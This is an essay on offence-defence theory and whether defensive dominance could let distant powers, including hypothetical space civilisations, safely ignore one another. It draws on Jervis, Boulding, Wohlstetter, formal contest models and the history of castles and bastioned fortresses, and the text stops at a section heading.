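# Could a strong advantage for defence let distant powers ignore one another?

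## What it would take for distant powers to ignore one another

States have no government above them, a condition political scientists call anarchy. Much of their research on war is about how separate powers can live in anarchy without fighting. One line of this research, offence-defence theory, starts from how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Robert Jervis gave the theory its best-known form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he argued that if defence had a big enough advantage and states were of similar size, conquest would hardly ever succeed and the lack of a world government would matter fairly little.

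Some writers go further and argue that if defence took so many fewer resources than attack that no power could hope to overcome another, powers could stay hostile for ever and still live in peace, without trust, treaties or a common ruler. They would have reached mutual irrelevance, in which no power needs to plan around what another intends or can do.

The idea appears mostly in writing about space settlement. Rob Wiblin, in a June 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reasons that if defenders have the advantage in a war between galaxies, violence will not be worthwhile and most civilisations will keep to themselves. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), lists strong defence among the things that could keep an early division of the stars from changing. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sandberg expects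 distance to give protection at some scales but not at others.

### Why a hostile neighbour might not matter

A threat requires both the ability and the will to do harm. Governments can observe another state's ability, at least roughly, but they have to guess at its will, including the will of its future governments. Jervis stresses that even leaders who are sincerely content with the way things are cannot bind their successors.

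Defence dominance is an offence-defence balance so favourable to defenders that even a much stronger attacker fails, or loses more than it gains. It is meant to spare a power from having to guess its neighbour's present or future intentions. If the attacker simply fails, it makes no practical difference whether the neighbour is friendly, lying, or about to be taken over by a fanatic. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this safety "unconditional viability", the ability of a power to survive whatever another power chooses to do.

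Stephen Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that where conquest is hard, states have less need for wider borders. They also have less reason to interfere in one another's internal affairs, because a hostile government next door can do them less harm. Even expansionist states hold back. The effect reinforces itself, since a state with secure neighbours has less reason to expect an attack from them.

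The other familiar routes to peace all still depend on intentions. Deterrence prevents attack by threatening retaliation, but the attack remains feasible. In Jervis's account of nuclear weapons, the victim cannot block an attack, but attacking makes no sense because the victim will destroy the attacker in return. Each side must therefore keep the other convinced that it would retaliate, and must hope that the other wants to survive.

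An agreement works only as long as the parties still want it. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised in return not to fortify its Pacific islands. Jervis thinks this gave both countries security for a while. But that security depended on Japan's aims, and by 1941 Japan wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies.

A single dominant power can also keep the peace by being too strong for anyone to fight, but everyone else then depends on its restraint. Jervis warns about a milder version, in which one state becomes invulnerable by outgrowing the rest and the others have little means of holding it to good behaviour.

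### What attack costs and what defence costs

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed in an attack compared with how much the defender must spend to stop it. The political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, express it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces.

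If a defender spends 10 billion dollars on its forces and an attacker would have to spend 50 billion to break through, the defender can hold off a rival that can raise 30 billion but not one that can raise 60 billion. If this five-to-one ratio held at every level of spending, the defender could shut out the richer rival too by raising its own budget to 13 billion, since breaking through would then cost 65 billion.

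Van Evera illustrates why such ratios give states less reason to strike first. Suppose a surprise attack reverses the balance of forces between two states, so that the side outnumbered two to one now outnumbers its enemy two to one. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to conquer, the reversal achieves little. If it needs only one and a half times, the reversal makes conquest possible, and both sides have a powerful reason to strike first.

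The ratio may change as budgets grow, however. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) studies this with contest success functions, which are formulas for calculating each side's chance of winning from what each side spends. In its simple models of ground invasion and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, increased spending by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. A ratio of five to one in the defender's favour at today's budgets is therefore weak evidence about the balance at budgets a hundred times larger.

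The condition that an attacker "fails or loses more than it gains" is also ambiguous. The rival with 60 billion dollars can win, but whether it should attack depends on how much it values the territory. Winning costs it 50 billion. If the territory is worth 20 billion to it, victory leaves it 30 billion worse off, and a rival interested only in wealth will not attack. If the territory is worth 70 billion to it, perhaps because the rival considers it sacred, the same war with the same weapons yields a gain of 20 billion.

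A defender can ignore a rival's wishes if attack is impossible, but if attack is merely unprofitable, the defender still has to know what the rival wants, which strong defence was supposed to make unnecessary. Wiblin argues that attack would be unprofitable. He says an artificial intelligence bent on making as many paperclips as possible would end up with fewer by invading another galaxy than by using up its own. He allows an exception for an attacker that values the other side's destruction for its own sake. Sandberg gives a less villainous example, in which a civilisation that cares above all about preventing suffering lives beside one that causes suffering and insists that the overall result is good. The first civilisation would have a reason to strip the second of its resources, whatever the material return.

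### Conquest, destruction and coercion

"Attack" can mean conquest, which takes what another power holds, destruction, which ruins it, or coercion, which extracts concessions by threat. A defence can stop one of these without stopping the others.

Before the First World War, the British argued that their navy was no danger to Germany. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could get Britain to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The Royal Navy could not conquer Germany, but in any quarrel it could coerce Germany by seizing its colonies and cutting off its trade, and the Germans knew this.

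Oceans have protected the United States from invasion even better than the German army protected Germany. But they do not stop nuclear missiles, so an enemy that could not conquer the country could still destroy it. Jervis wrote in 1978 that nearly everyone thought defence against nuclear weapons was impossible.

A country that can shoot down every missile can still be occupied by an army that gets ashore. If it buys its food overseas, a hostile fleet can also starve it into concessions without destroying anything. Britain depended on imports, which is one reason it wanted a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade.

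Resistance to coercion does not protect a government from attack. If a government could bind itself never to yield to threats, and could convince everyone of this, a blackmailer would gain nothing by threatening it. But an enemy that wanted to take its land or destroy it could still attack.

### The security dilemma

The Royal Navy is also one of Jervis's examples of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Britain needed warships to keep its shipping lanes open, but those ships also threatened any country with a coast to raid or trade to interrupt. States seldom have precautions as harmless to others as bars on a householder's windows. When one state arms, another takes fright and arms as well, and two governments that both wanted to be left alone may end up at war. Jervis argues that the dilemma weakens when defence is stronger than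 offence, and when others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

An arms race shows the effect of stronger defence most clearly. Suppose each side needs fifty cents of new forces to offset every dollar the other adds. If one side adds 100 million dollars, the other answers with 50 million, the first replies with 25 million, and total spending levels off at about 200 million. If offsetting a dollar took a dollar fifty instead, every round would be larger than the one before. Jervis comes closest to describing mutual irrelevance in the 1978 article when he adds that, where defence is much stronger than offence, a state can accept forces far smaller than its neighbour's and pay little attention to much of what the neighbour does.

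Jervis expects even more from being able to tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A state cannot invade another with a line of forts and fixed guns. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which hindered any army crossing the border, including its own. States that buy only such things can recognise one another as harmless, and a state preparing for conquest reveals its plans by what it buys. But most weapons serve both purposes. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops, though such missiles look purely defensive. Jervis judges that defence has had the advantage in most periods, but that forts have usually come with armies and mobile guns that could support an attack. He sees the doubly safe world, with strong defence and plainly defensive arms, mainly as a possibility.

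### Five conditions

For real powers to ignore one another, rather than merely to fight less often, a good deal has to be true at once.

1. Defence must hold against a much richer attacker. Jervis assumed states of similar size when he wrote that strong defence makes anarchy unimportant, and over long periods that is a lot to assume. If two powers start level and one economy grows two percentage points a year faster, it will be five times the size of the other in a little over eighty years. The five-to-one defence in the example above would then be no protection, unless the poorer power devoted a larger share of its income to arms.

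2. Defence must hold against destruction as well as conquest. A power that nobody can occupy, but that somebody can burn, still has to care who that somebody is and what they are thinking. Short of destruction, a threat to burn part of it may be enough to win concessions.

3. The advantage must last as technology changes. Castles and trenches both favoured defenders for a time, as Forethought points out, until attackers found ways past them. Writers on the far future often get around this by supposing that invention eventually comes to an end, leaving no new weapon to upset the balance. Any power that lives before that date has to keep watching its neighbours' laboratories.

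4. The transition must be safe. A rival that sees conquest about to become impossible has a reason to attempt it now. Defences may also arrive on one side first, and a state behind a good wall is freer to bully third parties. Jervis cites Churchill's report that in 1936 the German foreign minister looked forward to this: once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid and would adjust their policies. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* adds a more general worry. Its model has two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is very strong, because attack is difficult and a modest level of arms keeps the peace. As the advantage moves towards offence, their welfare falls and then partly recovers, so that it traces a U. Powers that start where offence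 is strong would have to cross the bottom of the U to reach the safe side.

5. Nothing else may give the powers cause to interfere. Jervis thought that if force became useless, states would make freer use of other instruments, though he doubted that these could often threaten a major state's vital interests. His comparison of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars suggests a harder problem. Britain, an island with stable politics, could watch upheavals on the Continent fairly calmly. Austria had strong powers on its borders, but it also feared that revolutions abroad would encourage its own subjects to revolt. Its foreign minister, Metternich, accordingly claimed a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states. Impregnable borders would have relieved Austria of the fear of invasion and left it with the fear of example.

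## Models of distance, strength and the cost of staying safe

Boulding's *Conflict and Defense* (1962) works out when two powers can both be unconditionally viable. It adapts an economic model of rival firms spread along a line, replacing the firms with countries. Each country is strongest at home, and its strength falls as its forces move away. Boulding called the rate of this fall the loss-of-strength gradient. *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968), by the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter, recounts one way of picturing it. A country has a certain number of men to send to war. The farther they go, the more of them have to carry supplies, and the fewer can fight.

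Two countries with home strengths a and b are a distance s apart, and an army loses strength c for each unit of distance it travels. An army from the first country therefore reaches the second with strength a − cs. The second country is safe if this is less than b, or equivalently if a − b is less than cs. Likewise, the first country is safe if b − a is less than cs. Both are unconditionally viable only when the difference between a and b is less than cs.

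Suppose the two countries have strengths of 100 and 70, and an army loses 1 unit of strength for every 100 kilometres it travels. If the countries are 2,000 kilometres apart, the stronger army arrives with 80 and defeats the weaker army's 70. If they are 5,000 kilometres apart, it arrives with 50 and loses. The weaker country is safe at any distance above 3,000 kilometres. In the 5,000-kilometre case, the two armies would be equal, at 60 each, at a point 4,000 kilometres from the stronger country and 1,000 from the weaker. Boulding assumed that fighting there would end in a tie, so the frontier would settle at that point.

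### How the safety ends

Better transport can remove the safety that distance provides. If ships and railways improve so much that an army loses only half a unit of strength per 100 kilometres, the stronger power arrives with 75 units after 5,000 kilometres and wins. The smallest safe distance doubles to 6,000 kilometres.

Unequal growth has the same effect. If transport doesn't change and the stronger power doubles to 200, it arrives with 150, and its neighbour would have to be more than 13,000 kilometres away to be safe. A neighbour 5,000 kilometres away would stop being safe after much less growth, when the stronger power had gone from 100 to 120. That takes a little over nine years at two per cent a year if the neighbour doesn't grow.

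The weaker country can also lose its safety when both grow at the same rate. If strengths of 100 and 70 double to 200 and 140, the gap widens from 30 to 60, and the safe distance rises from 3,000 to 6,000 kilometres. This is because an army in the model loses the same amount of strength per kilometre, however large it is. If armies instead lost a fixed share, say half their strength every 5,000 kilometres, only the ratio between the powers would matter, and doubling both would change nothing. A supply column whose porters need porters of their own behaves more like this. Distance would also protect much better against a rival that grew alone. With the attacker at 200 and the weaker country still at 70, the attacker would win at 5,000 kilometres, but the weaker country would be safe from about 7,600 kilometres instead of 13,000. Each further doubling of the attacker would add 5,000 kilometres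 to the safe distance.

A power can also shorten the distance by acquiring a base. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes how Boulding applied his diagram to the Cold War and concluded, with many reservations, that the United States would gain more on the Soviet Union by stationing forces in Europe than by increasing its total strength. In the example, a stronger power that could keep its whole army supplied at an allied port halfway would have only 2,500 kilometres left to cover, so it would arrive with a strength of 75 and win. A country that is safe at 5,000 kilometres therefore still has to care who controls the land in between.

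Boulding himself thought that stable national defence had disappeared, because bombers and missiles lose hardly any strength on the way to their targets. As c falls towards zero, so does cs, and even a small gap in strength leaves the weaker power unsafe.

### Miles and bottlenecks

Wohlstetter thought the straight line was wrong for ordinary armies too, and his Foreign Affairs article *Illusions of Distance* (1968) argued against relying on distance. He drew on studies of how much the United States and China could each deliver to possible battlefields in Asia. He reports that the United States could deliver four times as much to the border between Thailand and Laos from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450. Ocean transport had capacity to spare. Ports, railways and roads near the battlefield set the limit for both sides, and their condition did not depend on how far the supplies had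 come.

In *Strength, Interest and New Technologies*, Wohlstetter (1968) estimates that if Korea had been 2,000 miles farther from America, the annual cost of the Korean War would have risen by less than 0.3 per cent. He expected the difference in cost between near and far wars to shrink further. The C-5A, a transport aircraft about to enter service, would carry a ton of cargo a mile for a tenth of what it cost to do so with the DC-3. Rivals would get such equipment too, so he concluded that countries would have to watch for dangers from farther away than ever.

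These figures are strong evidence against the idea that distance protects a country. But in Thailand, India and Korea, American supplies would land, or had landed, at friendly ports. The United States had, in effect, the forward base of Boulding's Cold War argument. An invader facing a hostile coast has to fight for its first port, and the defender may control the bottlenecks beyond it. Wohlstetter himself says that local conditions can favour either the distant or the nearby side.

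He also objects to treating strength as one quantity. A country can be beyond the reach of an army but well within the reach of bombers, so the place where two powers are equally strong depends on the kind of force. For some forces the gradient is even reversed. In the 1950s, according to Wohlstetter, a bomber force meant to retaliate after a nuclear attack was cheaper and more effective with bases a continent away from the enemy, because closer bases were easier to attack.

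In *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, a review of Boulding's book, the economist Thomas Schelling (1963) suggests partly fixing this by measuring distance in transport cost instead of miles, so that an ocean can count as short and a mountain range as long. His more serious objection is that Boulding borrowed a model of firms but left out profits. Boulding never states what a victory is worth or what it costs, so his model of war cannot represent deterrence, intimidation, limited war or surrender.

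Schelling's example is a battle of 1444, in which a Swiss force outnumbered fifteen to one attacked the invading army of the French Dauphin. The Swiss all died, but they killed twice their own number. The Dauphin decided that his losses were too high and went home, whereas Boulding's arithmetic implies that the Swiss should have lost their country as well as the battle.

Political scientists still use the gradient, and *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that comparisons of national power go wrong without it.

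### From strength to chances of winning

In Boulding's model, the stronger army at a given spot always wins. A contest success function instead gives each side a probability of winning. In a common version, the attacker's chance of winning is mA / (mA + D), where A and D are what the attacker and the defender spend, and m is the offence-defence balance. If m is 1, equal spending gives equal chances. If m is one-fifth, the attacker must spend five times as much as the defender for an even chance.

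This changes the earlier example of a defender with 10 billion dollars and a five-to-one advantage. An attacker who also spends 10 billion wins 17 per cent of the time, and one who spends 60 billion wins 55 per cent of the time. The rival with 30 billion, whom the defender could hold off before, now wins 37.5 per cent of the time.

No budget brings the attacker's chance of success down to zero. Defence needs an advantage of 99 to 1 to hold a rival that spends the same amount to a 1 per cent chance, and 990 to 1 if the rival spends ten times as much. The formula multiplies the rival's budget by the technology of attack, so growth in either erodes even a huge advantage. If the rival's economy grows two percentage points a year faster and both powers spend the same share of income on arms, the defender's advantage halves about every 35 years, and an advantage of 1,000 to 1 is gone in about 350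 years.

Other contest functions are less gradual. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) analyses contests in which whoever makes the greater effort wins outright. If defence also had a fivefold advantage, an attacker who spent 49 billion against the defender's 10 billion would always lose, and one who spent 51 billion would always win. The defender still could not be certain of the outcome, because each side would have to guess the other's budget. In the paper's equilibrium, both sides vary their effort unpredictably, since a rival could narrowly outbid any effort it could foresee.

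### What it costs to deter an attack

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (circulated in 2021, revised in 2024), Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe use the gradual formula to work out how much two states lose by having no common government. The two identical states each have resources worth 1 in every period and spend some of them on arms. While peace lasts, each gets half of whatever they dispute. War eliminates the loser. It also uses up some of the winner's resources, but the winner takes everything in dispute and the loser's territory, and never needs arms again.

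The first version of the model fixes the level of arms and lets each state decide once whether to attack. Suppose arms take 0.1 of each state's resources, the disputed goods are worth 0.2 a period, the rival's territory is worth 0.5 a period, and war reduces resources by 0.2 every period afterwards. Each period counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. Peace is then worth 10 in total. An attacker gets 0.9 in the first period, win or lose, and another 13.5 if it wins. Attacking is better than peace if the chance of winning is above 67 per cent, which, with equal armies, requires m to be a little above 2.

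Higher arms spending makes war more tempting. If both states spend 0.5 instead of 0.1, a 41 per cent chance of winning is enough to make war worthwhile, because peace means spending at the higher level for ever and victory would end that.

Four outcomes are possible, depending on which side has the advantage and on whether it pays to attack a neighbour that is not attacking.

| | Attacking a peaceful neighbour pays | Attacking a peaceful neighbour does not pay |
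|---|---|---|
| Offence has the advantage | Both states attack | Peace is possible, but each attacks if it expects the other to |
| Defence has the advantage | One state attacks, although it would rather be the defender | Peace is the only outcome |

A defensive advantage therefore does not guarantee peace, because a state will attack at poor odds if victory is worth enough. But when the advantage is large enough, attacking is no longer worthwhile and peace is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither state would gain by acting differently. When offence is strong enough, war is the only equilibrium, unless the cost of war is so high that even certain victory would be worse than peace. In the example, that requires a war cost above 0.64 a period. The paper suggests that nuclear weapons may have made war this costly for much of the world.

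In the second version, the states choose how much to spend on arms in each period. Each wants to spend as little as possible, since it cannot consume arms, but it has to spend enough that its neighbour would be worse off if it armed for one all-out war. Under the model's equations, with the other values from the example, each state has to spend 0.2 per cent of its resources on arms when defence has an advantage of 100 to 1, 2.6 per cent at 10 to 1, and 13 per cent at 3 to 1. At about 2.3 to 1, the burden reaches a third of its resources. Below that, no amount of arms is enough, and the states go to war even though defence still has the advantage.

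Low military spending can keep the peace without giving states the unconditional viability that mutual irrelevance needs. Even when defence has a 100-to-1 advantage, a state that put all its resources into one attack would have about an 80 per cent chance of beating a neighbour that spends 0.2 per cent of its resources on defence. The stronger force stays unused because peace is nearly as good as victory and carries no risk. If both states valued each other's territory twice as highly, the share of resources each spends on its military at 10 to 1 would rise from 2.6 to 7.6 per cent, so each state still has to know what the other wants. To cut the chance of an all-out attack succeeding to 1 per cent, a state would have to spend 99 per cent of its resources on defence with a 100-to-1 advantage, or about 10 per cent with a 1,000-to-1 advantage.

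### Why welfare recovers when offence is very strong

The U-shaped curve of the two states' welfare turns upwards once war is certain and offence has the advantage.

One reason is that extra troops matter less. If two armies are equal and m is 1, making the attacker's army a tenth larger raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 per cent. If m is 10, the same increase raises it from 90.9 to 91.7 per cent. States therefore spend less on the war. This holds only if they care more about the present than the future, since perfectly patient states would spend everything to improve their odds.

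*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* illustrates this with Napoleon. In 1805 he marched on Austria with the 210,000 men he already had and occupied Vienna in just over two months. Russia was larger and poorer, so he could not feed an army off the land or count on a quick battle. He spent the first half of 1812 gathering supplies and 685,000 men, most of whom he lost.

The third version adds that wars are shorter when offence is strong. A war is now a series of operations, each with a 1 / (m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate and leading to another. A war lasts 1.1 operations on average if offence has a ten-to-one advantage, 2 if neither side has an advantage, and 11 if defence has a ten-to-one advantage. The draft prints this fraction upside down in its formula for the total cost of a war, which would make wars least costly where defence is strongest, but the argument in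 the text relies on the correct version. With this addition, the U-shape no longer depends on impatience.

However, the recovery in welfare on the offensive side does not help powers that hope to ignore each other. Welfare there is the total for both states, including the one that war eliminates, and it rises partly because the winner no longer has a neighbour to arm against.

That gain depends on the winner being able to disarm, and the paper's own history of Japan casts doubt on this. When Toyotomi Hideyoshi finished unifying the country in 1590, he had perhaps the most powerful army in the world and no rivals left to fight at home. In 1592 he sent it to Korea. The war lasted six years and killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

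The assumption that the states are identical matters more for the peaceful side. A rival five times as rich can put five times as much into an all-out attack, so a 100-to-1 advantage protects against it only as well as 20 to 1 protects against an equal. The assumed timing also disadvantages defenders, because both states choose their arms at the same moment and a state that sees its neighbour mobilising cannot respond before the attack. With time to respond, a defender could keep smaller forces in peacetime, but it would have to watch its neighbour.

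### When both sides spend more

In the gradual formula, doubling both budgets does not change the odds. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* discusses two cases, land invasion and software. Simplified versions of them show how increasing both budgets can instead shift the odds towards attackers at first and defenders later.

Two small armies on a long border leave gaps, and an invader can choose where to go through. Adding troops to both sides helps the invader at first, because it can send more through a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, any further troops make its line thicker.

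Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each has the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds one that the defender missed. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of finding a given flaw, the attacker gets in about 10 per cent of the time. If both search harder and the chance rises to 50 per cent, the attacker gets in 94 per cent of the time. If the chance rises to 99 per cent, the attacker's success rate falls back to about 10 per cent.

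A defender that has searched this thoroughly has little to fear even from a much richer attacker. An attacker with unlimited money would find all ten flaws, but nine times out of ten the defender would have repaired every one of them. More money stops helping the attacker here once it has found every flaw, whereas in the gradual formula a rich enough attacker always gets through. A defence needs a limit of this kind if it is to hold however much a rival spends.

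The advantage is permanent only if the number of flaws stays at ten and the border stays the same length. If an update adds ten new flaws, and each side has so far had an even chance of finding each one, the attacker can again get in about 95 per cent of the time. Most software changes constantly, so defenders may never find every flaw. On land, aircraft that can fly troops over the line reopen the gaps. Rising investment can therefore give defenders a lasting advantage where the ways of attacking are limited in number and nobody is inventing new ones. Elsewhere the advantage is temporary, and powers that start with small budgets have to get through the stage at which rising investment helps attackers.

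### What the models leave out

Boulding's model and the costs-of-anarchy model both contain only two powers. Schelling doubts that any two-country model could explain how the Americans, with French help, won their independence from Britain. Outsiders can also help an attacker, so a country that is safe from each of its neighbours alone may not be safe from all of them together. In Boulding's example, a power with a strength of 70 can deliver only 20 to a country 5,000 kilometres away. Four such powers attacking together can deliver 80, enough to defeat another country of 70.

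Both models also assume that everyone judges the odds correctly. Schelling points out that a model without uncertainty cannot explain Germany's gamble on a quick victory over France in 1914. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* warns that leaders have often overrated attack, and lists invasions that were supposed to be quick but turned into years of attrition, including Germany's of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's of Iran in 1980. Both invasions failed, but the countries that defeated them suffered terrible losses. To be left alone, a defender therefore needs its neighbours to know that attack is hopeless.

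Boulding also assumes that every power has a home an enemy can reach. Schelling's counterexample is the Vikings, who raided England from the sea and left before a larger force could gather. The English could not retaliate because the Vikings had no towns or fields within reach. Once the Vikings settled in England, they had towns and fields that the English could attack, and the English found them easier to deal with.

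The models' largest omission is destruction without conquest. In the example with 5,000 kilometres between the two countries, the stronger power arrives with a strength of 50 against the defender's 70. That is too little to occupy the country but may be plenty to burn its ports. Boulding's model treats the expedition as a defeat, and the costs-of-anarchy model has no payoff for a state that devastates its neighbour without taking control of it.

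## Fortresses, seas and mountains that once kept attackers out

In 1184 three allied armies invaded the county of Hainaut, which straddled today's Franco-Belgian border. Count Baldwin V had too few men to fight them in the open, so he abandoned his weaker castles, concentrated his men in the strongest, and ordered his vassals to devastate the countryside. He told them that the enemy would have to leave some time and "cannot take the lands with them". The historian John France, who tells the story in Nuova Antologia Militare's *Storia Militare Medievale* (2026), adds that the allies had joined the war for different reasons and withdrew when it looked likely to be long. Baldwin had escaped conquest, but his subjects had lost their crops. Much medieval war ruined the countryside without conquering it, and Boulding's model leaves this out.

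### What a castle did

A castle was a fortified private house that also served as a military base. The historian Bret Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, a series of essays on fortification, argues that sensible builders aimed to make an attack require more resources than a likely enemy could or would commit, rather than to make the castle impenetrable.

The earliest type of castle was a wooden tower on an earth mound with a fenced yard below. Men with axes could cut through the fence in an afternoon, but the attacker also needed a second party to keep the defenders under cover and a third to block the exits. Each party had to be strong enough to beat the garrison if it came out, so an attack that had once needed surprise and roughly equal numbers now needed several times as many men. Brauer and van Tuyll, in *Castles, Battles, and Bombs* (2008), cite a study of about 150 such castles in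 Belgium that found only five definite captures.

Castles increased the defender's advantage. According to Brauer and van Tuyll, storming one took between four and ten attackers for every defender, and some castles held out against fifty to one. The garrison at Caernarfon, in Wales, had shrunk to 28 men but held out through two sieges in 1403 and 1404 and inflicted 300 casualties. Besieging a castle could also cost far more than building one. King Stephen of England, who reigned from 1135 to 1154, spent £10,000 on besieging Exeter, about five times his annual income. At the end of the 12th century, an up-to-date castle cost around £1,000 to build.

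Large castles could strain even a king's finances. Edward I's eight castles in Wales together cost between £71,000 and £87,000, more than the English crown's average yearly income. The walls of one, Beaumaris, reached only half their planned height before the money ran out.

No castle was safe from an enemy who wanted it badly enough. Richard I of England built Château Gaillard above the Seine in the 1190s, at enormous expense. Philip II of France raised a very large army and spent months taking it from a garrison of about 160. John France thinks that only the scale of the war between the two kingdoms justified the effort. Brauer and van Tuyll likewise conclude that a good castle could deter an attack unless it stood somewhere vital. Attacks were seldom impossible, even though they were usually unprofitable, so a lord with a castle still had to know what his neighbours wanted.

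A lord also had to watch his neighbours because their castles were bases for attack. Horsemen could range up to 15 miles from a castle in a day. At Le Puiset, between Paris and Orléans, nobody dared come within eight to ten miles of the walls. Around the year 1000, the bishop of Limoges built a castle to protect his lands. A local lord, Jordan of Chabannes, took it as a provocation and defeated the bishop's forces, a small-scale example of the security dilemma. Lords who could not reach each other plundered each other's villages instead. Brauer and van Tuyll note that castles were good places to store the loot, and describe this feuding as fairly cheap for the fighters and devastating for everyone else.

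### Cannon and the angled bastion

Siege guns ended the castle's advantage. Builders had made castle walls tall to stop men with ladders, and limited budgets meant that tall walls were thin. Catapults seldom broke through them, but good cannon did. Devereaux, in the next part of *Collections*, recounts how an Ottoman army fired some 5,000 shots at the walls of Constantinople in 1453 and took the city. In October 1494 Charles VIII of France brought a mobile train of guns into Italy. The fortress of Mordano might have held up an earlier army for weeks or months, but Charles reached it on the 19th and sacked it on the 20th. Florence promptly surrendered, and by 1495 Charles had taken Naples.

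Italian engineers had an answer within a few decades. They built low, thick walls with a core of earth that absorbed cannonballs, which did not yet explode. A low wall is easy to climb, so the engineers protected it with gunfire from bastions, platforms shaped like arrowheads that jutted out from each corner. The slanted outer faces of a bastion deflected enemy shot. Guns in its sides covered the neighbouring bastions and fired along the foot of the main wall, where climbers would have to stand.

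An attacker now had to ring the town with his own fortifications, then either starve it or dig trenches towards it under fire. Devereaux counts the nine-month siege of Breda, begun in 1624, as fairly short, and the three-year siege of Ostend, begun in 1601, as fairly long. In 1578, just after the Spanish army in the Netherlands had crushed the Dutch rebels in battle, the English observer William Davison consoled himself with a soldiers' saying: "one good towne well defended sufficeth to ruyn a mightie army".

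Geoffrey Parker tests the saying in *The character of the Low Countries' Wars* (2004) by examining how Spain's army took towns over the following twelve years. The fifteen towns that fell only after a blockade all had bastions. Twenty-two towns without bastions surrendered as soon as the siege guns arrived. The army took nine towns by storm, and eight of them had no bastions.

Spain fought for eighty years to subdue the Dutch and largely failed. Between 1557 and 1653 its crown went bankrupt eight times, mainly because of military spending. Bastions helped the Dutch hold out, as did their control of the sea, which Spain never managed to take from them.

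Armies grew in sixteenth-century Europe even as fortifications improved, whereas in the costs-of-anarchy model stronger defence lets states keep smaller armies. Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, attributes the first major increase, in the 1530s, to the vast number of men needed to starve out a town with bastions. Charles V, the Holy Roman Emperor, brought 55,000 men to besiege Metz in 1552, and by 1574 Spain's army in the Netherlands had grown to 86,000. Machiavelli had correctly predicted larger armies, but they did not bring the shorter, more decisive wars he expected. Rulers who still wanted to conquer spent more to do so, and their neighbours then had larger armies to worry about.

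Fortresses also had to cover every approach. Francis I of France lined his border with the Netherlands with bastions, felt secure, and declared war on Charles V. Charles marched round through Lorraine, where the French had built none, and got within fifty miles of Paris.

Building fortresses could even weaken small states. Parrott, in *The Utility of Fortifications in Early Modern Europe*, studies Italian princes who built great citadels at Piacenza, Casale and Pinerolo but could not afford field armies to relieve them. France and Spain found these places both tempting and dangerous. Each garrisoned some of them, often to keep the other out, and the princes lost much of their freedom to manoeuvre.

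Bastions declined more slowly than castles. Shells that burst overhead could kill gunners on the ramparts from a distance, but Henry Shrapnel did not develop the first until 1784, and they needed better cannon and more precise fuses to work.

### Does strong defence break states apart?

Castles protected barons from kings as well as realms from invaders. The lords of Coucy, in northern France, defied royal commands for two centuries. Philip I of France told his son that the castle of Montlhéry, on the road from Paris to Orléans, had nearly made an old man of him. John France cites a count of 148 private castle sites in the region around Paris, where the French kings were supposed to be strongest. King Stephen attacked the castles of rebellious English barons one by one, but rebels still held much of his kingdom when he died.

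The American historian Carroll Quigley (1983), in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, made this into a general theory. He calls defensive weapons superior when they let people say "No" to an order and keep saying it. Rulers can then compel obedience only over smaller areas, so political units shrink and multiply. If defence stays superior for long enough, public authority disappears and only private authority remains. Quigley thinks this happened in Europe around 1000 BC and again around AD 1000. When attack gains the advantage, political units grow. He links bronze weapons, then iron weapons and cavalry, and later firearms with the rise of larger and larger states.

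The century after 1450 fits the theory well. Kings consolidated their realms just as cannon made castles obsolete, although Devereaux warns that consolidation had other causes too.

The origin of castles fits less well. In Devereaux's account, they spread because Charlemagne's empire was already breaking up and local lords had to protect themselves. In 864 Charlemagne's grandson Charles the Bald ordered the demolition of forts built without his permission, because people living near them were being robbed. Royal authority was therefore already weakening when private castles were still new, so castles did not start the fragmentation, though they may have made it harder to reverse.

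Rulers also used castles to build states. Edward I held Wales with them. In England between 1154 and 1214, the number of baronial castles fell from 225 to 179, while royal ones rose from 45 to 93. The king could outspend his barons because he never had less than £10,000 a year, while the average baron had about £200.

Bastioned fortresses are a bigger problem for Quigley's argument. They restored the defender's advantage without breaking up states, because no nobleman could pay for one and the large garrison it needed. Chinese city walls, with their massive cores of rammed earth, withstood cannon much better than European castles did, yet China was usually one empire.

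Quigley partly anticipates this by allowing for four complications. Political change may lag behind changes in weapons by a generation or a century. Better transport may favour large states even when firepower favours defenders, as railways did in Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870. Advanced weapons may need more wealth and skill than small states have. It also matters whether ordinary people can afford the best weapons and quickly learn to use them, as Americans could with the Winchester rifle around 1880.

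These qualifications are sensible, but a theory that allows a lag of up to a century and three other exceptions is hard to refute. The cases support the narrower claim that strong defence helps to split a country when small groups can afford it. If defence were cheap enough, it would protect provinces from their own capital as well as countries from one another, so there would be more powers that had to leave each other alone.

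### Herz and the hard shell of the state

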